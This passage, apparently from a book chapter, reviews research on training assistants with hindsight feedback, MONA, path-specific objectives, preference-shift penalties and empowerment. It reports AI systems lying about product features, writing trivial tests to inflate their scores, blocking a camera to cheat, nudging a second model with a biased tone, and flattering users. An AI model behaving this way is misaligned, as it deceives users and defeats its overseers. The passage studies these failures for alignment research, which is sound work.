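With PPO and immediate feedback, nearly all the customers were delighted, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Their average score was −0.71, and since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Hindsight feedback raised the average to 0.18. That is still modest, though even a perfect assistant couldn't average 1 if some customers had no suitable product to buy.

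*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to this work, examined what assistants trained on immediate feedback told customers about the cheapest product. When the assistant had no information about the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it could see that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it treated as true. They concluded that the training had weakened the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it had confused the model about what was true. Each misleading half-truth was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards.

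The original study found the same pattern when the assistant recommended restaurants or online courses. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback improved true utility. Both settings have the same structure as the shop, with three options and eight features each, so they extend the result only to the same kind of problem in new subjects. A diner might need to know whether a restaurant has vegan dishes, for example, which is as easy to check as a screen's resolution.

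The shopping training also affected performance on tests of truthfulness. On one set of questions from HaluEval, which asks a model whether an answer contains made-up information, the original Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time. Training with immediate feedback lowered that to 50%, about as good as guessing, while hindsight feedback left it nearly unchanged at 58%. On another group of tests for made-up information, hindsight feedback raised average accuracy from the original model's 44% to 50%.

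### The study with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, using a set of ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features or prices, read the model's pre-written replies, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

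| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. Those ratings correlated significantly with true utility, or how well people actually did, for the assistant trained on hindsight but not for the other.

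Participants learned the outcome within a session of about five minutes, and no one actually used a television. The researchers also told every buyer whether the product was suitable, while a real customer might never check. They assigned the requirements too, so participants couldn't change their minds about what they wanted. The study is good evidence that people rate advice lower once they learn it was false, but it doesn't measure how often they would learn this on their own.

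### The cheaper dishwasher

The hindsight in these results was partial, meaning that buyers learned only about the product they had bought. In one conversation, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them and costs $950, B has them and costs $770, and whether C has them isn't specified. The assistant trained on partial hindsight says that only A meets the requirement. The customer, who can't see the prices of the others, buys A and gets the racks they asked for.

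This purchase scores 0.81 (770 ÷ 950), so the customer has overpaid by $180 but sees no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which may still reward an assistant for hiding prices. They also tested "oracle hindsight", which reveals all the information, and found that it aligned satisfaction with true utility. In real life, people can seldom compare their choice with every alternative.

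The same gap could spare an assistant a lower rating when it talks people out of buying. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. The chatbot that hid a failed booking by talking its user out of a film festival might be rated just as highly under this kind of hindsight.

### When the customer's wants change

RLHS lengthens the horizon, which is a source of danger according to the incentive argument. The two are compatible because the effect of a longer horizon depends on whether θ, the user's wants, is fixed, as the formulas assume. If it is, looking further ahead exposes false claims and gives the assistant nothing new to exploit. But Carroll and colleagues' work on changeable reward functions showed that an assistant may be able to change the standards by which people judge it.

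Suppose the assistant persuades the customer that 8K isn't worth paying for, without lying about option B. The customer buys B and likes it. The table compares the total ratings for three approaches, using invented ratings out of 10. The customer gives one rating at the end of the chat and another each month.

| What the assistant does | End of the chat | Total after one month | Total after three months |
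|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that B has 8K | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Recommends C | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Persuades the customer that 8K doesn't matter | 5 | 14 | 32 |

Lying scores highest at the end of the chat, recommending C scores highest a month later, and persuasion scores highest three months later. Delaying the scoring by a month therefore removes the reward for deception, but delaying it by three months rewards the assistant for changing what the customer wants.

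RLHS collects a single rating after the outcome instead of a running total. With these numbers, that rating would favour persuasion after only one month, when the customer gives B a 9 and would have given C an 8. Hindsight feedback from real users is therefore close to the final reward in Carroll and colleagues' comparison. That reward scores everything by the person's final standards.

The shopping experiments could not reveal this problem because the simulated customer, unlike real users, had instructions that described the requirement as absolute. A customer with those instructions should have counted a television without 8K as a failure, however persuasive the assistant was.

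Persuading the customer to give up 8K might also be good advice, since someone who sits far from a small screen may not see the difference. Hindsight can help separate good persuasion from bad when the new preference depends on a belief that experience will test. If the customer wanted 8K for checking video footage, they will soon discover that B isn't good enough, and their rating will fall. But if they just liked the idea of owning the best, nothing that happens later will show whether they were right to give it up. Similarly, the tenant can rate the assistant highly without noticing that he has lost the habit of writing his own letters.

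### When the simulation is wrong or too short

Simulated outcomes will sometimes be wrong. To see how much this matters, Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the assistant's own, much weaker one. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. Inaccurate predictions make the ratings less reliable, but they don't reward lying as long as the errors are unrelated to the assistant's claims.

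A consistent error in the world model can still teach the assistant to give bad advice. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of televisions with an unlisted resolution have 8K, when only 20% do. Buying one then appears to be worth 0.60 instead of −0.60, so training favours recommending them. The assistant can score well without deceiving anybody, by steering customers towards whatever the simulation overrates. In the shop, the table of features keeps such errors small, but there is no such table for predicting what will happen if a user leaves her job. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for advice whose effects unfold in several stages.

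It may also be hard to keep the assistant's claims out of the prediction. A model has to read a conversation to simulate what the user does next. If the assistant said that option B has an 8K screen, the model may describe the user enjoying one. To prevent this, a developer would need to simulate the user's decision first, then have the model predict its outcome without seeing the chat.

Some consequences arrive after the simulation ends. For users with fixed wants, Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can distort a comparison between two assistants. If the simulation covers N steps after the conversation, the part it leaves out can change the difference between them by at most

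γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) ÷ (1 − γ)

Suppose each step is a day and γ is 0.99, so each day counts 1% less than the one before. A simulation that runs to day 7 can miss up to 92% of the largest possible difference between the assistants, while one that runs to day 365 can miss only about 2.5%. The limit shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, but a useful simulation might still have to cover a year. A one-week simulation could lead to an assistant being rewarded for telling a transplant patient to skip a dose, if the patient felt well until the second week.

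### Delayed judgements from real people

Much less evidence exists on how real people judge an assistant later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that collects a rating just after a conversation with a chatbot and another when the user opens a related email. Eight people used it for two weeks and produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force.

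This is a very small study, and most of the conversations were about homework. Only one of the five measures, trust, changed significantly, and it barely did (p = 0.045). Being asked to reconsider may also have made people more critical, as one participant reported. The researchers did not use the ratings to train a model.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most talked about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Even among people who considered their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed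 the advice.

An assistant rewarded whenever people took its advice would have scored well in this experiment, even though there was no sign of a lasting benefit. However, one conversation is a small intervention, and advice about a sore knee can be good without changing someone's general well-being. Talking about hobbies may also have done people some good.

Even severe consequences don't always correct a false belief. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which Claude users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions and appeared to act on them. The results included financial losses, damaged relationships and legal trouble, but most of the users still held the belief. They might reward the assistant even in hindsight, whereas the users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted would probably penalise it.

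Slingshot AI has trained Ash, its deployed chatbot for mental health support, on what users did later. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to predict users' behaviour, including whether they would gain an insight, agree with the chatbot or return within a certain number of days. They then trained the chatbot on a weighted mix of these predictions. In a three-week trial with about 6,700 users in each group, the new version raised the share of users who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points. Its users also expressed more insight and more positive feelings.

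Returning is a delayed outcome, but it isn't the same as getting better. The researchers could not measure changes in depression at this scale, because questionnaires are a burden and many people drop out before finishing them. They cite earlier work linking greater use of Ash to improvement in symptoms, but people who are improving may be more inclined to keep using it.

Zhu and colleagues' tests with simulated users show how return visits could mislead. When they selected replies only for how likely the user was to agree, predicted return visits rose by 1.47 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.54 points from the full mix of signals. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which the researchers attribute to users disclosing less, not to feeling better. Waiting several days to see who comes back therefore gives little protection against flattery.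 The full mix limits the problem by also rewarding signs such as insight, but the researchers had to choose the weights by hand.

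## Proposals that stop the assistant from being rewarded for influence

Hindsight feedback can remove the reward for false promises, but an assistant may still be rewarded for changing what the user wants. Other proposals are meant to remove the reward for influence itself. Developers could give a reply no credit for what happens later, calculate its reward as if the user hadn't changed, or penalize the assistant for changing the user too much.

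### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Myopic training doesn't reward an assistant for preparing the user for later, but it also doesn't reward it for asking a useful question or suggesting a better option.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose adding an overseer who judges where each step is likely to lead. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds later rewards to the credit for a step. MONA replaces them with the overseer's judgement:

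credit for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer has to give this approval without seeing what the step led to. The assistant can still learn to plan ahead, but training reinforces only plans that the overseer expects to turn out well.

In the invoice example, suppose the overseer's approval is the whole reward, and the overseer knows the completion rates and what each product is worth to the user. Attempting the script gets a reward of 4. Suggesting the template gets 3.09 if the template is worth 3 and 4.35 if it is worth 5, so training favours the suggestion only when it is better for the user. But if the overseer estimates the chance of a completed job, the suggestion gets 0.75 and the script gets 0.40. This restores the original incentive to suggest the template, even though the assistant gets no credit from later turns.

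Myopic training also doesn't prevent influence that takes a single reply. Suppose the assistant skips the suggestion and answers a request for a script with a finished template. If it completes 90% of templates and 70% of users accept one, it finishes 63% of jobs immediately, compared with 40% when it writes the script. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite sycophancy in individual replies as a problem MONA cannot fix. They advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

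### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on a coding task, using a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. The agent read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote the code. Its score depended mainly on how many of its own tests the code passed. A judge model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem.

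The tests' score had a tenth of the weight of the code's score. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both get full marks for correctness, and the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. With ordinary training, the test-writing step gets a credit of 0.70 for thorough tests (0.1 + 0.6) and 1.10 for trivial ones (0.1 + 1.0). With MONA, it gets 0.10 for either, because the code's score no longer counts towards that step.

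After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list of numbers, every test used a list that was already in order, and the agent's code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced higher average scores than MONA on the agent's own tests but lower ones on the researchers' tests. The researchers published these scores as curves, without final figures.

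Both agents tried trivial tests during training, so MONA's advantage didn't come from failing to discover the trick. MONA's reward didn't favour thorough tests, so its agent's better tests presumably came from habits the model already had. A model with worse habits might have kept them. The researchers had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

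### Blocking the camera

A simpler experiment used a four-by-four board. The agent gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can get around this by pushing a box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the following results from data that the original team had released.

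| Final behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Scores once, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

This is close to a best case for MONA, because the researchers calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When they added a lot of random error to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so after training with MONA.

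Heath took the percentages from the original team's data, so they are not an independent replication. His own small experiments replaced the perfect approval with the predictions of models that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has few chances to cheat, so the result is better evidence about how hard it is to build a good overseer than about safety.

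### What MONA costs

A MONA agent will usually earn less of the reward that developers measure, because it isn't trying to maximise the total. This was an advantage in the coding task, where the measured reward was misleading. Where the reward is accurate, the agent may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it.

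With MONA, an agent can do more than copy its overseer. The researchers prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do from each new situation, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. It can try many next steps and choose the best, even if the expert would have chosen a worse one.

MONA's creators advised against using it on the AI systems of 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect reward hacking and correct the reward. Unfinished work that Redwood Research described a year later suggests that reward hacking is already hard to detect on some long tasks.

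### When the user is also the overseer

The researchers conclude that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, but does have an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive. It can therefore still gain by misleading whoever gives that approval.

If the user gives the approval, the assistant can influence the person who rewards it. Suppose the assistant praises the template until users expect it to be worth 6. They would then value the suggestion at 5.4 (0.9 × 6) and the script at 4. If the template is actually worth 3, the suggestion would bring them only 2.7. MONA would remove any reward for lowering a user's standards over several conversations to get better ratings later, but the assistant would still be rewarded for overselling the template now.

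Training on people's ratings of single replies already resembles this arrangement, except that users may react to how a reply feels without considering what it leads to. Meta's training on hearts and Williams and Carroll's therapy training both worked this way and taught chatbots unwanted habits.

A separate overseer would help, but only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on how somebody else responds to the assistant. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a loan task. An agent read an application, wrote a summary that was not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that the correct answer was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. An agent that ignored nationality could be right at most 70% of the time.

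With ordinary training, the agent learned to describe English applicants in a more doubtful tone and to rely on that tone when deciding. MONA prevented this when a judge model rated the summary on its own. The researchers then gave the summary to a second model that was not being trained, and based the approval on whether that model made the correct decision. The biased tone returned because the agent had learned to nudge the second model.

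CollabLLM's reward could in principle have the same problem, because an assistant could score higher by nudging the simulated user, but the fixed goal limits what this could achieve.

A similar conflict arises with RLHS, which shows evaluators the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this can reward plans whose early steps influence the later judgement, so they prefer to keep outcomes hidden. But an evaluator who can't see outcomes is easier to fool with a false claim about a television. A developer can't both show and hide the outcome for the same rating, so either choice leaves one of these weaknesses.

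The coding and loan experiments used a language model, but neither involved a conversation with a real or simulated user, so they don't show how well an overseer could judge suggestions made to real people.

### Leaving the user's change out of the calculation

A developer could also keep the long horizon and exclude only the rewards that the assistant gets by changing the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe how to do this with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For an assistant, a simple version has two paths:

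assistant's reply → user's wishes → reward

assistant's reply → quality of the work → reward

If a path runs from the reply through the user's wishes to the reward, the assistant may have an incentive to change those wishes. The method removes the arrow from the reply to the wishes, along with any indirect route between them, when it calculates the reward. In reality the reply may still change what the user wants. The calculation ignores that change and uses the wishes the user would have had if the assistant had done something else, called the default action:

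reward that counts = reward after the actual reply, with the user's wishes as they would be after the default action

In the invoice example, the default could be to attempt the script without comment. The reward is then calculated as if the user still wants the script after hearing about the template, so the assistant completes the job 40% of the time either way. If γ is 0.9, the turn spent on the suggestion lowers its reward to 0.36. The assistant no longer gains by suggesting the template, even when the template is worth 5 and the suggestion would help. If a user asks for a template unprompted, the assistant can still earn its reward by making one.

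Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the idea with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new method takes the long path, because the method calculates its reward as though the person were still blocking the short one.

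The researchers then made this agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short way. They consider this flexibility useful in many situations, since the agent can respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. Similarly, an assistant trained this way would still give the template to a user who had been talked into it by accident.

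### What a developer would need to know about the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call things "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as political beliefs. An assistant's designer has to decide what is delicate. If the designer protected the user's wishes but not their beliefs, the assistant could still gain by falsely telling the user that a script worked. Protecting all beliefs too would deny the assistant credit for benefits that came from teaching the user something true.

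The designer also needs to estimate how the delicate part would have developed without the assistant's influence, and the paper gives three ways to do this.

| Estimate | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Wishes stay as they are | What the user wants before the reply |
| Wishes follow a set rule | How such wishes usually change |
| Wishes develop as they would with a trusted assistant | How this user would respond to that assistant |

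The user's original request may be enough to tell what they would have wanted without the assistant's influence when the task is a single script, but it would be a poor guide over a year of career advice.

Experiments can fill this gap directly only for effects that take one step. Measuring the rest would require a user who had heard the suggestion and lived with its effects on the work, but whose wishes had developed as though they had never heard it. No such user can exist, so developers would have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. A simulated user with a fixed goal, like CollabLLM's, gives something close to the simplest estimate.

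### Influence without an incentive

The researchers tested the method on preferences using Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, in which readers become more interested in whatever they see. Training with each of the three estimates changed readers' interests less than ordinary training did, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, slowed the change at first but led to more change later, because it eventually made the recommender more accurate.

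None of the methods stopped readers' interests from changing. Even random recommendations changed those interests a little, and accurate recommendations changed them faster because readers saw the same topics more often. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

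Users' wishes may not be stable in this sense. Someone who hears about a template first might settle for it regardless of why the assistant suggested it, and a model might suggest templates simply because they were common in its training text. The method would not reward that habit, but it might not remove it. The paper's tests did not include a language model or real users.

### Charging for a change in preferences

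A penalty can discourage these side effects too, because it depends on how much the user has changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users. Their recommender got three scores for each item a user chose:

- how much the item appealed to the user's current preferences
- how much it would have appealed to their starting preferences
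- how much it would have appealed to the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picked at random

If the recommender shifted someone's taste towards items they would never otherwise have liked, only the first score would rise. The penalised version maximised the equally weighted sum of all three scores. The table shows total scores per user, and the long-horizon versions were trained to account for later engagement.

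| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Myopic with penalty | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 6.20 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | 1.99 | 3.61 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | 3.10 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its choices had almost no appeal when judged by the users' starting preferences. The penalty made its choices more appealing by that measure but reduced engagement by about 30%. The myopic recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less strongly.

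A real company can't directly observe its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 10,000 records of earlier choices. Recommenders trained with this model behaved much like the others. The model overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised long-horizon version, at 7.17 against a true 3.36, but its estimate for the penalised version was close, at 15.15 against a true 15.52. A company using the model would have picked the right version but underestimated how far the other one shifted its users.

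In the invoice example, a similar penalty would add a second score that values the result by the user's original standards, with 1 for a finished script and 0.3 for a template. Attempting the script earns 0.40 on both scores. Suggesting the template earns 0.75 for completion and 0.309 by the original standards. With equal weights, the suggestion still scores higher, by 1.06 to 0.80. Training favours the script only if the second score has more than about 3.8 times the weight of the first.

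If the template is worth 5, the suggestion gets the higher score on both measures, so no weight would discourage it. This kind of penalty can therefore distinguish a helpful suggestion from a harmful one, whereas the path-specific method treats them alike. But it works only if the developer can measure the template's value by the user's original standards. A completion reward was attractive because nobody had to measure that.

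The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would be rewarded, and it involved no real people. They also had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. Such a rule is easier to write for clicks on a list than for a conversation, where a user can object, ask for more information or change the subject.

### A budget for influence

Instead of charging for each change, a developer could set a maximum. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how far an assistant may move someone's preferences away from a baseline, which is how those preferences would have developed under some other course of action. If D(t) is the distance from the baseline at step t, the limits are

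D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B

D(t) ≤ δ at every step

B limits the total over the whole period, and δ limits any single step. Within these limits, the assistant can do whatever it estimates is best for the person's well-being.

Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how quickly preferences change, but the formula instead limits how far they can be from the baseline. If δ is 0.3, a user's preferences could go from 0.3 below the baseline to 0.3 above it in one step, a change of 0.6, without breaking the rule. To limit the rate of change, the formula would have to compare preferences at each step with those at the step before.

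The budget can also block teaching. For example, a student may start out wanting only the answers to her homework. Over ten weekly lessons, an AI tutor makes her keener to work problems out for herself, moving her 0.05 further from the baseline each week, to a distance of 0.5. By then the tutor has used 2.75 of its budget. Because the lessons worked, she stays at 0.5, and each further week uses another 0.5. With a budget of 3, the tutor goes over the limit one week after the lessons end.

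An assistant that pushed her just as far, but whose effect wore off after two weeks, would use only 1 unit of the budget. A lasting lesson therefore counts more heavily against the budget than a brief manipulation. That makes sense if the change is harmful, but teaching is meant to produce lasting change.

### The baseline decides what counts as influence

The result changes if the AI tutor is compared with a human tutor, which Kanwal and Tran suggest may be the right baseline in education. If a human tutor would have made the student equally keen, the distance is zero and the AI tutor uses none of its budget. If the AI tutor does better than the human would have, the extra improvement counts as influence.

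The choice of baseline can also reverse how an assistant is judged. In the earlier case, half of the users value the template at 3 and half value it at 5. Half of all users choose it with the frank assistant, while the pushy assistant talks 70% of each group into choosing it. A silent assistant never mentions it. In the table, distance is the difference in the share of users who choose the template.

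| Baseline | Silent assistant | Frank assistant | Pushy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users never hear about the template | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Users get frank advice | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

With a limit of 0.3, the first baseline allows only the silent assistant, while the second allows the frank and pushy assistants but not the silent one. The users and assistants are the same in each row.

The pushy assistant passes in the second row partly because averages can hide influence. Compared with frank advice, it raises the share choosing the template by 70 percentage points among users who should keep the script and lowers it by 30 points among those who should switch, so the changes partly cancel out. Kanwal and Tran's formula also compares average preferences, so a developer who applied it to all users together could miss a chatbot that manipulated only 2% of them. Separate limits for different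 kinds of user would help only if the developer knew which groups to check.

No baseline is neutral. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender, but these also shifted their simulated users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the long-horizon recommender. Random replies from a chat assistant would be meaningless, so a developer would have to compare the assistant with no assistant, an older version, a cautious version or a human adviser. Keeping users close to what they would have done alone can also preserve an addiction or a prejudice. Kanwal and Tran accept that their limits may be unsuitable in such cases, because the person may need help to change.

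Whoever sets the limits must therefore decide which changes are good for people, even though the limits might seem to avoid that decision. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the size of the budget or the measure of distance, and they report no experiments with language models or users.

They propose further rules that could make the limits less crude. One requires that people still endorse what happened in hindsight. But people would judge it by the preferences they have at the end, so Bob, who became a conspiracy theorist, would approve. Another rule forbids the assistant from making the beliefs behind a user's preferences less accurate. This would stop an assistant from exaggerating what the template can do, but would let it say frankly that the script will probably fail. An assistant that described only the template's real advantages would be harder to judge, because everything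 it said would be true.

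## Empower: training an assistant to leave the decisions to the user

Methods that penalize or cap changes to a user's preferences require an estimate of what the user would otherwise have wanted. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Empower, that doesn't require this estimate. It trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and to stop when the programmer has a choice to make. The training requires only finished programs, not user ratings.

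### Measuring choice in bits

Empowerment measures how much a person's own actions can affect what happens next. Ellis and colleagues use a version called effective empowerment:

empowerment = H(action) − H(action | future)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do. The second is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the outcome. If the observer can tell from the outcome what the person did, the action made a difference.

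Suppose a programmer is equally likely to sort a list of customers by name or by date, so her choice has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the finished program always sorts the way she chose, her empowerment is 1 bit. If an assistant overrides her and always sorts by name, no one can tell from the program what she chose, and her empowerment is 0. If the program follows her choice 90% of the time, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

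### Stopping at a decision

Empowerment can't be larger than the first term in the formula. If nearly everyone would write the same next line, that term is close to zero, so the programmer loses almost no influence by letting an assistant write it. Empower turns this into training examples in four steps:

1. Cut a finished program at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how likely the rest of the program is, token by token.
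3. Keep the longest stretch after the cut whose total probability is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

For example, a programmer has written the first two lines of this program, which adds up an order and takes 10% off if it comes to more than $50:

```python
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total += price
if total > 50:
    total *= 0.9
```

The table gives invented probabilities for what comes next.

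| Next piece | Probability | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| `total +=` | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| `price` | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| `if total >` | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| `50:` | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In their simulated tests, Ellis and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.80. The assistant would then learn to write `total += price` and stop, leaving the programmer to offer a discount, add postage or just print the total. In their study with real people, they used a much looser threshold of about 0.06, because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it. With that threshold, the assistant would also write `if total >`, deciding that something depends on the size of the order and leaving only the amount to the programmer.

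### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three small open models on solutions to 4,138 programming contest problems. Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, wrote the solutions and also played the programmer in the tests. It accepted or rejected each suggestion and then wrote up to 10 tokens of its own. The table shows the share of 554 new problems that Gemma solved with each assistant.

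| Assistant | Untrained | Trained to write the next 20 tokens | Trained with Empower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.0% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.2% | 8.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.6% | 8.8% | 17.0% |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over an assistant with more conventional training. That is close to the largest gain in the full results, where the smallest is 31%. The results also don't include a score for Gemma, the simulated programmer, working alone. Gemma was larger than any of its assistants, so it might have done better without them.

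In a second set of tests, Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer. With an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens at a time, it accepted 54% of suggestions and solved 15.6% of the problems. With the Empower version of the same assistant, it accepted 32% and solved 28.2%. Rewarding accepted suggestions would therefore have favoured the untrained assistant, even though the programmer solved fewer problems with it.

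### The study with 18 programmers

Each participant worked on one of two Python problems three times. They first spent up to 25 minutes on it alone, then up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One had been trained with Empower, while the other had no further training and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Untrained | Empower |
|---|---|---|
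| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 22% | 78% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 39% | 61% |
| Suggestions per person | 333 | 208 |
| Suggestions accepted | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 12.9 | 9.6 |

All these differences favour Empower, although the one in relevance could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, but people accepted fewer suggestions from the Empower assistant (about 17, compared with about 21 from the other) because it interrupted them less. Ellis and colleagues don't report how many participants solved their problem with either assistant.

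The participants had already worked on the problem alone, so most of them probably knew how they wanted to solve it before an assistant made any suggestions. The study therefore shows that people with a plan prefer an assistant that interferes less with it. It provides little evidence about users who are still deciding what they want, and those users are easier to steer.

### No completion score to raise

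In the invoice example, an assistant could raise its completion rate by talking users into a template. Empower doesn't use completion rates, satisfaction ratings or a guess at the user's goal. The assistant learns to reproduce existing programs, which its suggestions can't change, so the training can't reward it for changing what a user wants.

The fixed text provides this protection, so a developer who used effective empowerment as a reward in live conversations would lose it. Suppose a user is 95% likely to choose the invoice script over the template and will get whichever she chooses. Her choice is easy to predict, so her effective empowerment is only 0.29 bits. If the assistant made her equally likely to choose either, it would rise to 1 bit. The assistant would therefore be rewarded for unsettling someone who had already made up her mind. The original definition of empowerment, from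 2005, avoids this by measuring the most influence a person could have, regardless of which option they are inclined to choose, so her empowerment would be 1 bit in both cases.

Ignoring the user's goal is also a disadvantage when the goal is clear. *AvE* (2020), which describes an earlier method of training assistants by empowerment, reports that the method could not outperform an assistant that knew what the person wanted.

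### Long menus and poor options

A person who can reliably get any one of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of empowerment. Two good invoice templates therefore give a user 1 bit, while 16 bad ones give 4 bits. The measure depends only on how many outcomes the user can reliably get, not on whether any of them is worth having.

Long menus are also harder to choose from. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that allows for mistakes. If all k options are equally easy to get, and p is the chance that a person ends up with the one they wanted, it comes to

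power = log₂(k × p²)

In one version of their model of human error, p is 88% with 2 options, 60% with 6 and 28% with 20. The person's power is then 0.63 bits with 2 options, 1.09 with 6 and 0.65 with 20, so an assistant that maximised it would offer about 6. But the measure still weights every possible goal equally, so six bad templates score as well as six good ones.

It doesn't rule out manipulation either. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs made everyone's goals easier to reach.

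Giving one person more options can also leave somebody else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to empower one simulated user on a small grid that the user shared with a bystander. In 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted at random. In some cases the assistant stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective reduced the problem, but the user then reached fewer goals.

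### Whose habits count as predictable

Empower uses a language model to identify obvious text. Ellis and colleagues used the untrained assistant for this, without giving it the problem each program was meant to solve. Another model had written the programs, and no human decisions went into the training examples, so text counted as predictable if one model could predict what another had written.

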